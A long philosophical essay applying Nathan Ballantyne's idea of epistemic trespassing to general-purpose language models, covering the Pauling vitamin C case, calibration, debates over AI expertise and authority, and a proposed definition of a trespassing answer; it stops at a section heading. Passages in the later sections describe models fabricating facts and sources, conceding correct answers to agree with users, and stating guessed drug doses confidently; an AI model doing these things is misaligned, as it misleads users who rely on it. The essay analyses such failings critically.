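# Epistemic trespassing by AI systems that answer questions in every field

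## What epistemic trespassing is

Epistemic trespassing means confidently judging a question in a field where one lacks the necessary evidence or skills. The term comes from Nathan Ballantyne's *Epistemic Trespassing* (2018), a philosophy paper about human experts who make judgments outside their expertise. Philosophers have since debated what is wrong with trespassing and how often it is excusable. Very few have applied the idea to AI, although general-purpose language models now answer questions in medicine, law, physics and history, all in the same tone.

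Ballantyne's leading example is Linus Pauling, an American chemist who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for campaigning against nuclear weapons. Pauling later claimed that very large doses of vitamin C could cure the common cold and treat cancer. Medical researchers ran trials, found no such effects and dismissed him as a crackpot. He accused them of fraud and careless science in a campaign that makers of vitamin C tablets paid for.

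The evidence on cancer is less clear. In 1976 Pauling and a Scottish surgeon, Ewan Cameron, reported on 100 patients with terminal cancer who had received 10 grams of vitamin C a day, by drip for ten days and then by mouth. According to the National Cancer Institute's *Intravenous Vitamin C (PDQ®)*, a summary for health professionals, these patients lived on average 300 days longer than 1,000 matched patients from the same hospital. But the patients weren't randomly assigned to the two groups, so the groups may have differed from the start. Two later randomized trials found no significant difference in symptoms or survival, but their patients took the vitamin only by mouth. Pharmacologists later showed that taking it by mouth keeps the concentration in the blood below 0.3 millimolar, while a drip can raise it to 20. Of two small trials of the drip alongside chemotherapy published in 2024,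 one found no benefit in prostate cancer and the other found longer survival in pancreatic cancer. US regulators have not approved the treatment.

Pauling was also not a complete outsider to medicine. *Linus Pauling, vitamin C, and the common cold* recounts that his 1949 work on sickle cell disease laid the groundwork for molecular medicine. He tried to get better evidence, too. *Bias against Vitamin C in Mainstream Medicine*, which takes his side, reports that the US National Institutes of Health rejected every application he and Cameron made to fund randomized trials.

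None of this justifies Pauling's confidence. Whether someone trespasses depends on the evidence and skills they have when they make a judgment, and in the 1970s nobody had the controlled trials needed to support a firm claim about cancer. If some use of vitamin C against cancer does turn out to work, Pauling will have been partly right, but he still had no good reason to be so sure. Ballantyne likewise holds that when trespassers are right, it is by luck.

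### Fields, experts and hybridized questions

The account depends on two terms that Ballantyne uses in a special sense. A *field* is a set of questions or topics. It can be as broad as biochemistry or extremely narrow, and it need not match a university department. Fields can also overlap. Biochemists and molecular biologists, for example, study some of the same questions with different tools.

An *expert* in a field, at a given time, has enough of the relevant evidence to answer the field's questions reliably or responsibly, and enough skill to interpret that evidence well. Each field therefore has an evidence threshold and a skill threshold. Experts meet both, but they can still differ in depth and disagree with one another.

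An expert in this sense answers a field's questions from the evidence and has the skill to weigh it. Lay people can often accept an answer responsibly too, by trusting an expert's word. Ballantyne separates this kind of expertise from the credentials that let someone speak with authority in public. Experts can still be wrong, as Isaac Newton was about many things, but he was an expert in the physics of his day because he had the evidence then available and could assess it well. Experts also don't need a firm answer to every question in their field, because some questions are open and part of expertise is being able to tell which.

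Some trespassing is easy to spot, as when an astrophysicist tells an interviewer that philosophy is useless. Ballantyne worries more about a less obvious kind, which arises from *hybridized questions*, his term for questions that need evidence or skills from two or more fields to answer properly. The question of what killed the dinosaurs, for example, draws on palaeontology, geology, climatology, oceanography and other fields.

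A question can also become hybridized while people are working on it. From the 1950s to the 1980s, philosophers treated "Are we free?" as a question for conceptual analysis and tested their principles against imaginary cases. Then neuroscientists and psychologists began studying it, and some scientists claimed to find unconscious precursors of apparently free choices. Experimental philosophers, who study philosophical intuitions by experiment, began to examine what influences people's judgments about the imaginary cases. A philosopher who kept answering the question in the old way became a trespasser without changing fields. For this reason, Ballantyne thinks trespassing is common among ordinary researchers, not just among celebrities speaking in public.

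Two thresholds give three ways to fall short. Suppose a chemist pronounces on a cancer drug.

- The chemist may lack both oncology's evidence and its skills, having neither read the trials nor learned how to judge one.
- The chemist may lack only the evidence: trained in clinical statistics, say, but unaware of what the trials found.
- The chemist may lack only the skills, having read every trial without being able to tell a sound comparison from a biased one.

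The chemist without the skills may be the hardest for outsiders to spot, because someone who can cite all the right papers sounds like an expert.

Ballantyne's paper deals with people who are experts in some field. *Trespassing Onto Other Experts' Turf*, which he wrote with the psychologist David Dunning, extends the word "trespassing" to untrained people who reject expert judgment and substitute their own. It describes a survey by Dunning's laboratory on vaccines, climate change, genetically modified organisms and nuclear power. The people who dismissed scientists' conclusions were overwhelmingly those who knew little about how the scientific method limits what scientists can claim.

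### Why recognizing a trespass should lower confidence

Ballantyne's central principle is that experts who realize they lack another field's evidence bearing on a view they hold, or its skills for weighing that evidence, have a reason to be less confident in that view, unless they also have reason to accept a *defence*. A defence is a reason to think that this particular act of trespassing breaks no epistemic norm, or rule of good judgment.

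Suppose someone has answered a question they know to be hybridized, and they are at best a novice in one of the fields involved. They have then formed their view without some of the relevant evidence or skills. That isn't a reliable or responsible way to answer such a question, so they should hold the view less firmly.

A metaphysician who realizes that she knows no neuroscience learns something about how she arrived at her belief about free will, but no new fact about free will itself. Philosophers call this *higher-order evidence*. Similarly, a pilot who finds out that the cabin air is thin has good reason to distrust the fuel calculation he made a minute ago, even though the thin air doesn't affect how much fuel is in the tank. Such evidence can lower confidence in a true belief as well as in a false one.

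It would be easy to take the principle for something much stronger, namely that nobody may hold a firm view while leaving relevant evidence unexamined. Ballantyne rules this out with the case of a mechanic who knows two tests for a certain engine fault. One takes five minutes and the other several hours, and both are fairly reliable. The mechanic runs the quick test, finds no fault, and stops. She has no idea what the long test would have shown, and her belief that the engine is sound is perfectly reasonable all the same. (If lives hung on the engine she might have to run the long test anyway, but Ballantyne puts that down to practical norms.)

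The mechanic is entitled to her view because she has good reason to think that the quick test is enough by itself. The trespasser lacks such a reason, because recognizing that a question is hybridized already gives one reason to doubt that a single field's resources are enough to answer it. The trespasser's fault is therefore relying on a method that they have grounds to think is inadequate for the question. Someone who really did have an adequate method could ignore the neighbouring fields in good conscience.

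A person who notices that they are trespassing can learn the other field. When scientists announced that free will was an illusion, the philosopher Alfred Mele studied enough of the science to judge what it showed. A trespasser can also retreat to a narrower question, such as whether freedom is compatible with determinism, although that question may turn out to be hybridized too. A third option is to make the claim conditional ("if the neuroscientists are right about this, then that follows"), which Ballantyne counts as staying within one's own field. He also mentions an "easement", or permission to cross, which a trespasser gains by having experts from the other field test the answer.

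All these remedies leave people free to look into whatever they like. Ballantyne distinguishes *investigating* a question from *holding a confident opinion* on it, and only the opinion requires expertise. A chemist may read about viruses, form hunches and propose experiments. Pauling does both in a passage from *Excerpts from Vitamin C and the Common Cold by Linus Pauling*. He suggests that vitamin C works through interferon, a protein that infected cells produce, and labels this a hypothesis that no experiment has yet tested. That is unobjectionable as investigation, but the same passage takes for granted that vitamin C is effective against colds and treats only the mechanism as open. Because a writer can hedge one claim carefully and leave the next unhedged, each claim has to be examined separately rather than judged by the general tone.

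Ballantyne does not work out how far the principle should lower someone's confidence in a given case. The principle also can guide only people who recognize that they are trespassing, and trespassers typically don't. He cites the Dunning-Kruger effect, the finding that people who know little about a subject tend not to notice how little they know. DiPaolo (2021), in *What's wrong with epistemic trespassing?*, objects that an account of the wrong should also cover trespassers who never admit to trespassing. His own account focuses on the audience and treats trespassing as an abuse of an expert's authority that neglects how vulnerable novices are to it.

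These two accounts differ in some cases. A chemist who privately holds a groundless view about cancer has a problem on Ballantyne's account but has hardly abused anyone's trust. Ballantyne does count harms to others, including misled bystanders and the time real experts spend correcting mistakes, but he treats them as additional to a fault in the judgment itself.

### Defences

A trespasser who has a good defence may keep their confidence. Ballantyne considers three, and thinks that each is seldom available.

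One defence of trespassing is that the other field has nothing relevant to offer. Sometimes this is plainly true. Astrologers have skills that other people lack, but those skills are not a reliable way of finding anything out, so an outsider may dismiss astrology without studying it. A similar defence is that one has good reason to think the other field's evidence could only support one's own view. Both claims are hard to establish from outside. To find out that a field has nothing to offer, a person has to learn it or rely on someone who knows it, and anyone who learns it has stopped trespassing. In debates that span several fields, the evidence also rarely all points one way. And people are much too quick to dismiss work that they don't do themselves. Ballantyne, who works on the theory of knowledge, says he has lost count of the philosophers from other specialties who have told him that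 one of its best-known puzzles was a complete waste of time.

One defence of trespassing is that evidence from the trespasser's own field settles the matter. If that evidence amounts to a proof, the opinions of experts in neighbouring fields hardly count. Ballantyne replies that anyone who believes they have conclusive evidence on a live question needs to explain why informed people remain unconvinced. Usually the most likely explanation is that the evidence isn't conclusive.

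Ballantyne expects one of the most popular defences of trespassing to be that the trespasser's skills transfer to the other field. He finds it in the biologist Richard Dawkins, who has suggested that philosophers of religion have no expertise that a scientist would lack. But even someone with excellent transferable skills still needs to know enough of the other field's evidence. There are also reasons to doubt that skills often transfer. Psychologists' experiments show that quite small changes of setting can prevent it, and the trespasser normally has no track record in the new field that would show whether it had happened. Advice such as "consider both sides" is also of little use to someone who doesn't know the other side's best evidence. Ballantyne and Dunning add that skills are less likely to transfer the further the new field is from the trespasser's own.

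Ballantyne allows that someone might find a defence that covers more cases. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, think that he and others have already been too strict, and that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers suppose. But they add a requirement that may be harder to meet. Even with both the skills and the evidence, a justified trespasser must also know when to defer and to whom, which means taking the existing opinions in a field very seriously and dissenting with care. They regard this as a kind of know-how that comes from long experience in a field, so newcomers almost always lack it.

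In the Noahpinion post *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, the economist Noah Smith raises a different objection by asking who gets to set the boundaries of expertise. Ballantyne partly answers this by treating fields as sets of questions, which no profession owns just because it studied them first. Still, somebody has to judge which evidence and skills a question requires, and the people best placed to judge often have an interest in keeping outsiders out. For the vitamin C trials, the relevant question is whether the trialists had better methods than Pauling. Their methods were better in that they randomized, but they also tested a different treatment from the one Pauling and Cameron had reported on.

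### How a language model gets its breadth

People usually enter fields one at a time, by studying them. A *generalist model*, a language model that a company offers to the public for questions in any field, acquires its range of subjects differently.

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. Its developers run it over an enormous amount of text and keep adjusting its internal settings so that the tokens that did come next get higher probabilities. They use the same procedure for a cardiology paper, a lease and a school essay on Napoleon. To predict each of them well, the model has to learn some of the patterns of cardiology, property law and history, so it acquires breadth as a by-product of learning to predict text.

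Anthropic trained its model Claude Opus 5 on more than 10 trillion tokens of text, including software code, mathematics, prose in many languages and synthetic text, according to its *Training Data Summary* (2026). OpenAI says it trained GPT-5.6 on public material from the internet, data from partner organizations, and material that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also reports more than a million hours each of audio and video, partly as transcripts and captions.

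After this stage, a model continues text, which is not quite the same as answering questions, so developers train it further. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer. The developers then use *reinforcement learning*, in which they have the model produce many answers and adjust its settings to make the better-scoring kind more likely. Anthropic's summary lists such preference data among the training material. OpenAI also uses reinforcement learning to train its models to reason before they answer.

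This later training probably explains much of the uniform voice, since a manner that raters like in answers about cooking can carry over to answers about tax. Its weakness is that a rater who doesn't know tax law can tell which of two answers reads better but may not know which is correct.

Many models can also search. The model writes a query, and the surrounding software runs it and adds the pages it finds to the text the model works from. The search supplies new evidence for a single answer but doesn't change the model's settings.

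### Abstention and calibration

*Abstention*, one of two measures of how a model handles questions it cannot answer well, is declining to answer or saying that one does not know. It is the nearest thing a model has to withholding an opinion, and ordinary tests tend to hide it. If two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, and one invents answers to the other 40 while the other abstains, a test that counts only correct answers gives both a score of 60. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) criticizes standard benchmarks for this. In its example, a medical triage system that reports having no reliable information about a drug interaction is much safer than one that makes up a dose and expresses 80% confidence in it. Counting only correct answers also rewards guessing, because a guess might earn a point and an abstention cannot.

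*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and the actual rate of being right. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every level of confidence *c*,

P(correct | stated confidence = *c*) = *c*.

If a model is well calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be right. If only 60% are right, the model is overconfident by 20 points at that level. Calibration differs from accuracy. A model that gives 50% confidence to each of its answers on a set of yes-or-no questions, and gets half of them right, is perfectly calibrated, but its answers are no better than guesses.

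An average over many subjects can also hide the failing that Ballantyne describes. Suppose a model attaches 80% confidence to each of 100 answers in physics and 100 in tax law, and gets 95 of the physics answers and 65 of the tax answers right. Overall, it is right on 160 of 200, or 80%, so it looks perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence in the tax answers was 15 points too high.

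## Whether a system with no home field can trespass

The people in Ballantyne's examples all started with a field of their own, such as Pauling, a chemist who wrote about cancer, and Dawkins, a biologist who wrote about God. Ballantyne states his principle for people who are "experts in one field", and he calls expertise "a status of thinkers". A generalist model has no home field, because its developers trained it on every subject at once, and philosophers disagree about whether it thinks. So it isn't obvious that a model can trespass at all.

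Some definitions of epistemic trespassing don't require a home field. For Levy and Varley, a trespasser is anyone who lacks expertise in a domain but gives an opinion on it based on their own assessment of the evidence. Ballantyne and Dunning also apply the word to untrained people. Under these definitions, a model with no home field could still trespass. How many of its answers would count as trespassing depends on what kind of expert, if any, the model is.

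### Three readings of a generalist model

A model that is an expert in many fields doesn't trespass when it answers questions in those fields, just as a doctor who is also a qualified lawyer may speak about both subjects, but it can still trespass in other fields. "Many fields" here usually means whole disciplines, such as medicine and law, while Ballantyne's fields can be far smaller. He remarks that when people call someone an expert in a vast discipline, they normally describe a social standing rather than real command of the evidence. A high mark on a medical examination may also reveal little about expertise in a small field, because the examination samples questions from all over medicine and may include only one about drug doses for newborns with kidney failure, or none.

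Suppose instead that a model is an expert in nothing, like a very well-read layperson. In a footnote, Ballantyne calls laypeople trespassers too, though he leaves his discussion of them for elsewhere. He has in mind people who knowingly reject what experts think, whereas a model trained on experts' writing will often repeat it. If the model counted as a trespassing layperson, every confident answer it gave to a technical question would be trespassing, from the boiling point of ethanol to the dose of a rare drug. Calling all of these answers trespassing would not help a user decide which to doubt.

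A model that is an expert in nothing might seem to be a fraud as well as a trespasser. *Pseudoexpertise*, an analysis of people who pass for experts without being experts, distinguishes the two by what a person claims. Its example of a trespasser who is not a pseudoexpert is Neil deGrasse Tyson, the astrophysicist who called philosophy useless but never claimed to be an expert in it. Generalist models seldom claim a qualification either. But the companies behind them offer them for questions on any subject, and a user could reasonably take that offer as a claim of competence.

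The third possibility is that a model is an expert in some narrow fields and not in others. This fits Ballantyne's definitions best, because his fields can be very narrow. A model might meet both thresholds for common drug interactions in adults but neither for rare ones in newborns. It would trespass if it answered the newborn question as confidently as the adult one. A critic would therefore have to argue for trespassing field by field.

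On this reading, a model may also differ from a human expert in how predictable the limits of its knowledge are. A cardiologist knows a great deal about hearts, a fair amount about lungs and kidneys, and perhaps very little about contract law, and other people can tell from her training roughly where her knowledge ends. A model's competence may not follow such a pattern, and the model may answer a difficult question correctly but fail an easier, closely related one. How much a given model's reliability varies between fields has to be measured.

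### The dispute over AI expertise

Calling a model an expert in even one narrow field assumes that software can be an expert. Ferrario, Termine and Facchini deny this in *Experts or Authorities?* (2024). They work within virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge by the knower's intellectual abilities. They argue that accuracy doesn't make an AI system an expert, because expertise requires a relation to understanding that such systems lack and intellectual abilities that they don't show.

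They do allow that if a person successfully makes an AI system part of their own thinking, the resulting hybrid may count as both an expert and an authority. A radiologist who knows when to overrule the software that reads her scans would presumably qualify. The idea helps less with generalist models, because many of their users are laypeople. If someone who knows no oncology asks a model about a cancer drug, and the model has no expertise of its own, it is hard to see where the pair would get any.

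Ballantyne's standard for expertise is less demanding. His two thresholds concern evidence and skill, and he mentions understanding only as something that experts have in different depths. Anyone who takes "skill" to require understanding must conclude that no model is an expert in anything, but if skill is judged by performance, whether a model has expertise remains an open question that can be tested.

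*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) distinguishes epistemic authority from expertise, which people in this dispute tend to confuse. *Epistemic authority* is relative to the listener. A source is an authority for someone if it is in a substantially better position than they are to answer the question, and they correctly see that it can help them. *Expertise* is an absolute threshold. Suppose a model answers 70% of questions about inheritance tax correctly, a particular user would get 40% right alone, and a competent tax adviser would get 95%. The model is then an authority for that user but not an expert. It would be worth consulting, but it would still be trespassing if it answered in an adviser's confident tone.

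Lange thinks that some AI systems already are authorities. He recognizes that this conflicts with theories on which an authority must have beliefs, and concludes that those theories are wrong. That won't persuade anyone who finds the theories more plausible than his claim about AI systems. His practical advice is more cautious. He says users should treat a system's output as one reason among others, not as a replacement for their own reasons. They should withhold or reconsider deference when the question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system, the system shows bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable source disagrees, or the user has evidence that the system plausibly didn't consider. Answering a question outside the validated domain is close to trespassing as the listener would see it.

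The philosopher Rico Hauswald would change the definition of authority so that AI systems can meet it. *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* (Mizrahi, 2025) sets out his reasoning. On the standard view, an authority must know or understand much more than a novice does, which requires beliefs, and language models supposedly have none. Yet users depend on language models much as novices depend on experts. One could resolve this conflict by denying that models are authorities, granting that they have beliefs, or revising the standard view. Hauswald takes the third option. According to *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (Bell, 2026), he defines an authority as something that gives indications of truth strong enough that a person ought to believe accordingly.

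Bell objects that this makes a tree's rings an authority on the age of the tree. The objection seems right about the word "authority", which ought to mean more than a reliable sign. But a tree also can't trespass, because its rings can't be read as an answer to questions outside their range. A generalist model answers questions on any subject, and its answers take the same form whether or not they are reliable.

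Mizrahi objects that language models are "bullshit machines" in roughly the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning they produce statements without regard for truth. He also objects that something that can't take responsibility for its outputs doesn't deserve the respect due to an authority. Hauswald replied in the journal Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective with *Why Shouldn't There be Reliable "Bullshit Machines"?* It's a fair question, since a source could be indifferent to the truth and still be right nearly all the time.

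Boisseau (2026) argued against the popular comparison of AI systems to human experts. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that people who draw the comparison are trying to show only that AI can be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They add that "scientific instrument" and "expert" need not exclude each other, and that AI may be a new kind of case that falls under both. But if the comparison supports only authority, it cannot show that a model isn't trespassing, because a source can be far better than its listener and still lack what the field requires.

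### Pritchard's argument from belief

Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, makes the most direct challenge to treating a model as any kind of informant. Generative AI means systems that produce text, images and the like, including language models. Pritchard distinguishes trust in people, such as a friend who can betray you, from trust in objects, such as a car that can only disappoint you. To deserve the kind of trust that people place in one another, he argues, an informant must at least present what they believe to be true.

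He illustrates the condition with a case from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey. A creationist schoolteacher teaches evolution, and teaches it well, because her job requires it, but she believes none of it. A pupil who gave up creationism because of her lessons would feel betrayed on finding out. Pritchard thinks generative AI fails the condition more completely than the teacher does, or even a liar, because it can't believe or disbelieve anything. His reasoning runs as follows:

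1. Developers trained the system on enormous amounts of human text, so that it learned to mimic human thought and reasoning.
2. Mimicking thought is not thinking, even where the results look the same.
3. The system therefore doesn't understand the language it produces.
4. Nothing can believe a statement that it doesn't understand.

On this view, a chatbot resembles a thermometer. People who trust it as they would trust a person have fallen for the "ELIZA effect", named after an early chatbot whose users believed it could think.

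The argument is weakest where it infers a lack of understanding from mimicry. Training rewards correct prediction, however the system arrives at it. A system that could follow a proof would predict its last line better than one that knew only which words usually end a proof. And a system that solves a previously unsolved problem can't have copied the answer.

Functionalists, who hold that a mental state is whatever plays the right role in a system, have reason to resist the argument. For them, believing that a drug is dangerous with alcohol means being in a state that shapes what a person says about the drug, warns a patient about, and would serve that patient at dinner. If something in a model did all this consistently, functionalists would have grounds to call it a belief, however the model acquired it. They would have much less reason to if the model gave the warning only when the question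 used certain words.

The sceptics also have a positive case. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes language models as systems that move between pieces of language without forming beliefs or models of the world. It lists seven differences from human judgment, in grounding, parsing, experience, motivation, causal reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and value. It warns that plausible wording takes the place of evaluation, so that people feel they know something without having judged it.

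Pritchard says there is a general consensus that generative AI has no real understanding, but he cites a survey by Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer, *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models*, which suggests the question is more open. Bell also presumes that current systems have no mental states, but calls this a presumption and notes that the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever are optimistic even about present-day systems. The evidence doesn't settle the issue, so a definition of trespassing that depended on it would be of little use for now.

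Trespassing is about missing evidence or skills, and an informant can have or lack those whatever they believe. The schoolteacher doesn't believe her own lessons, yet Pritchard himself says that her pupils "can and should rely on" what she tells them. Her lack of belief matters to whether she has betrayed them, but not to whether the lessons rest on good evidence. A sincere teacher who knew no biology would believe her lessons but lack the evidence for them.

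### Pritchard's argument from safety

Pritchard's second argument would stand even if models had beliefs. He grants that generative AI is usually right, but argues that anything worth trusting must deliver its outcome *safely*, meaning that the outcome could not easily have failed to happen. A parachute that opens 99% of the time, but very nearly fails on every jump because of a design flaw, is statistically reliable, yet nobody should trust it.

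He applies the same idea to knowledge. Someone who concludes from the long odds that their lottery ticket has lost will almost certainly be right, but they don't know that it has lost, because they would have been wrong if a few balls had fallen slightly differently. Someone who reads the result in a respected newspaper does know, because a misprint would take a failure of the newspaper's checks, which is a larger change. The odds alone can't explain the difference, since a newspaper might well misprint a number more often than one particular ticket wins a national lottery.

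Pritchard argues that generative AI is like the parachute. It gives accurate answers by default because developers trained it to mimic expert answers, but it also fabricates facts, and even sources, in surprising places. When a user points out a fabrication, the system usually concedes at once. Pritchard takes this as a sign that the system was neither confused nor lying. He calls the underlying condition "epistemic indifference", a term from the historian Johan Fredrikzon.

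The quick concession is weaker evidence of indifference to truth than it seems. Language models tend to agree with the user, which is called sycophancy, and a model that gives up correct answers as readily as wrong ones isn't recognizing errors when it concedes. This behavior fits indifference to truth, but it fits equally well with a system that had the right answer and learned to agree with the user. Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, thinks that indifference varies between models. She argues that a model can produce statements without first assessing whether they are true, but that with suitable guardrails it need not.

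The distinction between reliability and safety holds up better, though it supports a narrower conclusion than Pritchard draws. Suppose testers ask a model *n* questions, many times each and in slightly different words, and write *r*ᵢ for the share of tries on which it gets question *i* right. Its overall reliability is the average:

*R* = (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ) / *n*.

Now take two models and 100 questions. One model gets 95 of the questions right on every try and the other five wrong on every try. The second model gets each question right on 19 tries out of 20. Both have *R* = 0.95. But when the first model is right, asking again would have brought the same correct answer, and when the second is right, it could quite easily have been wrong. (Pritchard doesn't treat "easily" as a probability, so *r*ᵢ is only a rough stand-in.)

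Real models can be fragile in this way. Many systems pick each token partly at random, so the same question may get a different answer the second time. Lange mentions a 2023 finding that language models' answers to multiple-choice questions vary with the order of the options. A person whose answers changed for that reason would not understand the subject well. But a model may be fragile on one kind of question and steady on another, so it makes more sense to ask whether it is safe in a particular narrow field than whether generative AI is safe as a whole.

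Pritchard could reply that this helps only people who can tell the bad questions from the rest. A user of the steadier model who can't might easily have asked one of its five bad questions. Their habit of trusting the model would then have led them to a false belief, even though the answer they actually got was stable. This is a good reply, and it explains why Pritchard allows that people can gain knowledge from generative AI if they check its answers instead of trusting them. It also explains why a generalist model's breadth is a problem for its users, who can move from a steady field to a shaky one with a single question.

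Ballantyne thinks that trespassers who turn out to be right are lucky. Put more exactly, in terms of safety, the lucky trespasser's answer is true, but if the question or the circumstances had been slightly different, the trespasser would have given a false answer in the same tone.

### "Reliably or responsibly"

Ballantyne's experts have enough evidence to answer their field's questions "reliably or responsibly". The "or" could matter a great deal for a system that is often right but can't answer for anything. (He may not have meant much by it, since elsewhere he says that answering a hybridized question "reliably and responsibly" takes resources from several fields.)

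People can have evidence and skill without being reliable, as Newton's careful but often mistaken physics shows. Conversely, a teaching assistant who knows no chemistry but has the answer key to a chemistry test will be right about every question on it and unable to answer others. Ballantyne wouldn't call the assistant an expert, because the answers rest on someone else's evidence and skills. Reliability therefore counts as expertise only when it comes from the answerer's own evidence and skill, and the best outward sign of this is continued reliability on questions for which nobody supplied the answers.

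"Responsibly" is also ambiguous. It can mean handling the evidence with proper care, which seems to be what Ballantyne means when he writes of responding responsibly to the available evidence. It can also mean being answerable for what one says, as a doctor is when she can lose her licence. Mizrahi's objection concerns answerability, as does a problem raised in Koskinen's *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* (2023). Koskinen writes that philosophers of science largely agree that scientists who depend on work they can't check need to trust one another, and that only agents who can be held accountable are capable of such trust. Opaque AI tools don't fit this account.

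A model can show care in at least a behavioural sense. A reader can see whether an answer about a drug took account of unfavourable trial results without deciding whether the model has a mind. Answerability is harder to find in a model. Suppose an accountant and a model both get 97% of a certain kind of tax question right. The accountant has a licence to lose and clients who may sue, and therefore has a motive to follow changes in the law and correct old mistakes. The model has no such motive, so the company that offers it or an outside tester has to keep checking its answers.

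Ballantyne's example of the mechanic suggests how much it matters to check that a method is reliable. She could skip the slow test because she knew the quick one was reliable. A mechanic who used the quick test without any idea whether it worked would get the same results but have much less right to her confidence. Similarly, a model might be reliable in a narrow field where nobody has tested it. Its confident answers there wouldn't be trespassing, since it would have what the field requires. But nobody would yet be entitled to say so, and users would have no good reason to rely on those answers.

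### Whether the wrong lies in the believer or the effect on listeners

Ballantyne mainly criticizes how trespassers form their judgments. If models form no judgments, that criticism would not apply to them, and an account centred on the audience looks more promising. DiPaolo wants an account to cover trespassers who never admit to trespassing, explain what is wrong in the cases that first drew attention to the problem, make that explanation depend on the involvement of expertise, and explain why some kinds of trespassing are worse than others. His own account, that trespassers abuse an expert's authority over novices, is about human experts, but parts of it apply surprisingly well to models.

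DiPaolo's account doesn't depend on whether a model recognizes a limit. Its requirement of expertise is harder to apply, because a model that was an expert in nothing would have no expert authority to abuse. But listeners may still grant it authority. Someone who got excellent help with a spreadsheet and a cover letter may then ask the same system about a lump in their neck, and trust the medical answer more because of the earlier help, much as people gave Pauling's views on vitamin C more weight because of his Nobel prizes.

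Abuse also needs someone to commit it. If Pritchard is right, a model can no more abuse authority than a thermometer can. But the company that offers the model for every subject can neglect the vulnerability of novices, for example by releasing a model that sounds just as confident in fields where tests have shown it to be weak. On this extension of DiPaolo's account, the people who design and sell the system wrong the listener through the model's answers.

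Novices are vulnerable because they usually can't see where a speaker's expertise ends. *Advocacy*, a study that draws on interviews with 47 climate scientists, raises this concern about scientists who speak as authorities on other topics, because the public trusts them to stay within their field and lacks the knowledge to notice when they leave it. Even the scientists interviewed found it hard to say where one area of expertise ends and another begins.

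Human speakers give some clues that they are trespassing. Satta, in *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony*, argues that judges and jurors can often use a witness's credentials and track record to recognize trespassing. A generalist model has no degree in any subject, so its credentials can't show when it has left its field. Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots*, examines the strategies people use to judge more familiar sources and finds that chatbots pose a new problem for those strategies. Lange adds that AI systems show no hesitation or self-doubt that might warn a user. This is truer of image classifiers than of language models, which can express doubt, though not necessarily where it is warranted.

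The two accounts differ in the following example. Suppose a model states, without any basis, an exact dose of a heart drug for a two-year-old. It gives this answer in an automated test that nobody reads, to a paediatric pharmacologist who spots the problem immediately, and to a frightened parent. If the wrong lies entirely in the effect on listeners, only the parent's case is clearly wrong. If it lies in how someone came to the judgment, all three answers are equally faulty, provided that the model counts as someone who makes judgments.

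It seems that the answer has the same defect each time and that the listener's situation determines how much the defect matters. The test that nobody read was still a bad result, and a developer who looked at it afterwards would want to fix it before a parent asked. An account that required a misled listener would make trespassing depend on who happened to ask. DiPaolo's concern for novices helps explain why some trespassing answers are much worse than others, and who should have prevented them.

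### A working definition for answers

Bell proposes treating an AI system *as if* it were a human informant for the purpose of a particular question, as long as the known differences between the two don't affect the answer to that question. Whether a person's judgment is trespassing depends on their evidence, skills and confidence. A model also draws on only some of the evidence, handles it well or badly, and conveys some degree of confidence. The differences Bell lists, which include the model's lack of belief, sincerity and any personal stake in being right, affect whether anyone can blame the model, but not whether its answer has enough support.

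There is a precedent for moving the test from the speaker to the output. In the debate over whether language models produce bullshit, Wyatt, in *Output first*, proposes dropping definitions like Frankfurt's and looking at the quality of what the models produce. The same move gives a definition of trespassing for models:

*A model's answer trespasses if it gives a confident judgment on a question in some field, and the system that produced it lacks enough of that field's evidence, or enough skill in interpreting that evidence, to answer such questions reliably.*

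A *judgment* here is any claim the answer presents as true. A line in a short story isn't one, and neither is an accurate report of what a named guideline recommends. *Confident* describes what the wording conveys to a reader, so a flat statement counts as confident even without a word like "certainly". The *system* includes any search results or documents the model works from, so the same model may trespass without them but not with them. The system has *evidence* if that evidence can affect its answer, and it has the *skill* if it still answers correctly when the wording changes and when the cases are new. *Reliably* refers to questions in that field, however well the model does on average elsewhere.

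Under the definition, being wrong is different from trespassing. A model that is excellent at organic chemistry but gets one reaction wrong has made an ordinary mistake. If a model guesses a paediatric dose, it has trespassed even if the guess is right. It could have avoided this by abstaining or by making clear that the figure was a guess. A general disclaimer is less likely to help. Satta argues that expert witnesses don't avoid trespassing merely by adding that they aren't speaking as experts, and the same seems true of an answer that opens with "I am not a doctor" and then states an exact dose as fact.

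As with people, an answer that trespasses may still have a defence. The definition also includes no threshold for reliability, and Ballantyne gives none for human experts either. For a model, somebody has to choose a threshold for each field, and the rate at which the field's own experts get the same questions right is a reasonable starting point.

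## Whether reading a field's literature gives its evidence

A model's evidence comes from the text its developers trained it on, the pages it finds by searching, and what the user tells it, and almost all of this is writing. Besides reading, human experts run experiments, see patients, argue with colleagues and hear about failed projects, and much of what they learn that way is never published. The table lists five kinds of evidence that a field's experts often have but its publications lack.

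| What experts have | Example | What a search tool can add |
|---|---|---|
| Unpublished and negative results | A battery material that several laboratories tried and dropped | Little, unless somebody posted the result |
| Craft knowledge | Which step of a published method needs adjusting | Some, from forums, videos and shared code |
| A sense of which papers to discount | A professional-looking paper that specialists ignore | Retraction notices and published criticism |
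| The facts of the case at hand | A patient's kidney function | Usually nothing, so the user has to supply them |
| Work newer than the model's training data | A trial published last week | Most of it, if the tool finds the paper and can open it |

Ballantyne's threshold requires only enough evidence, so cardiologists can meet it even though none has read every paper on the heart. A gap in a model's evidence therefore matters only if filling it would make the model's answers in that field noticeably more reliable.

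### Results that nobody published

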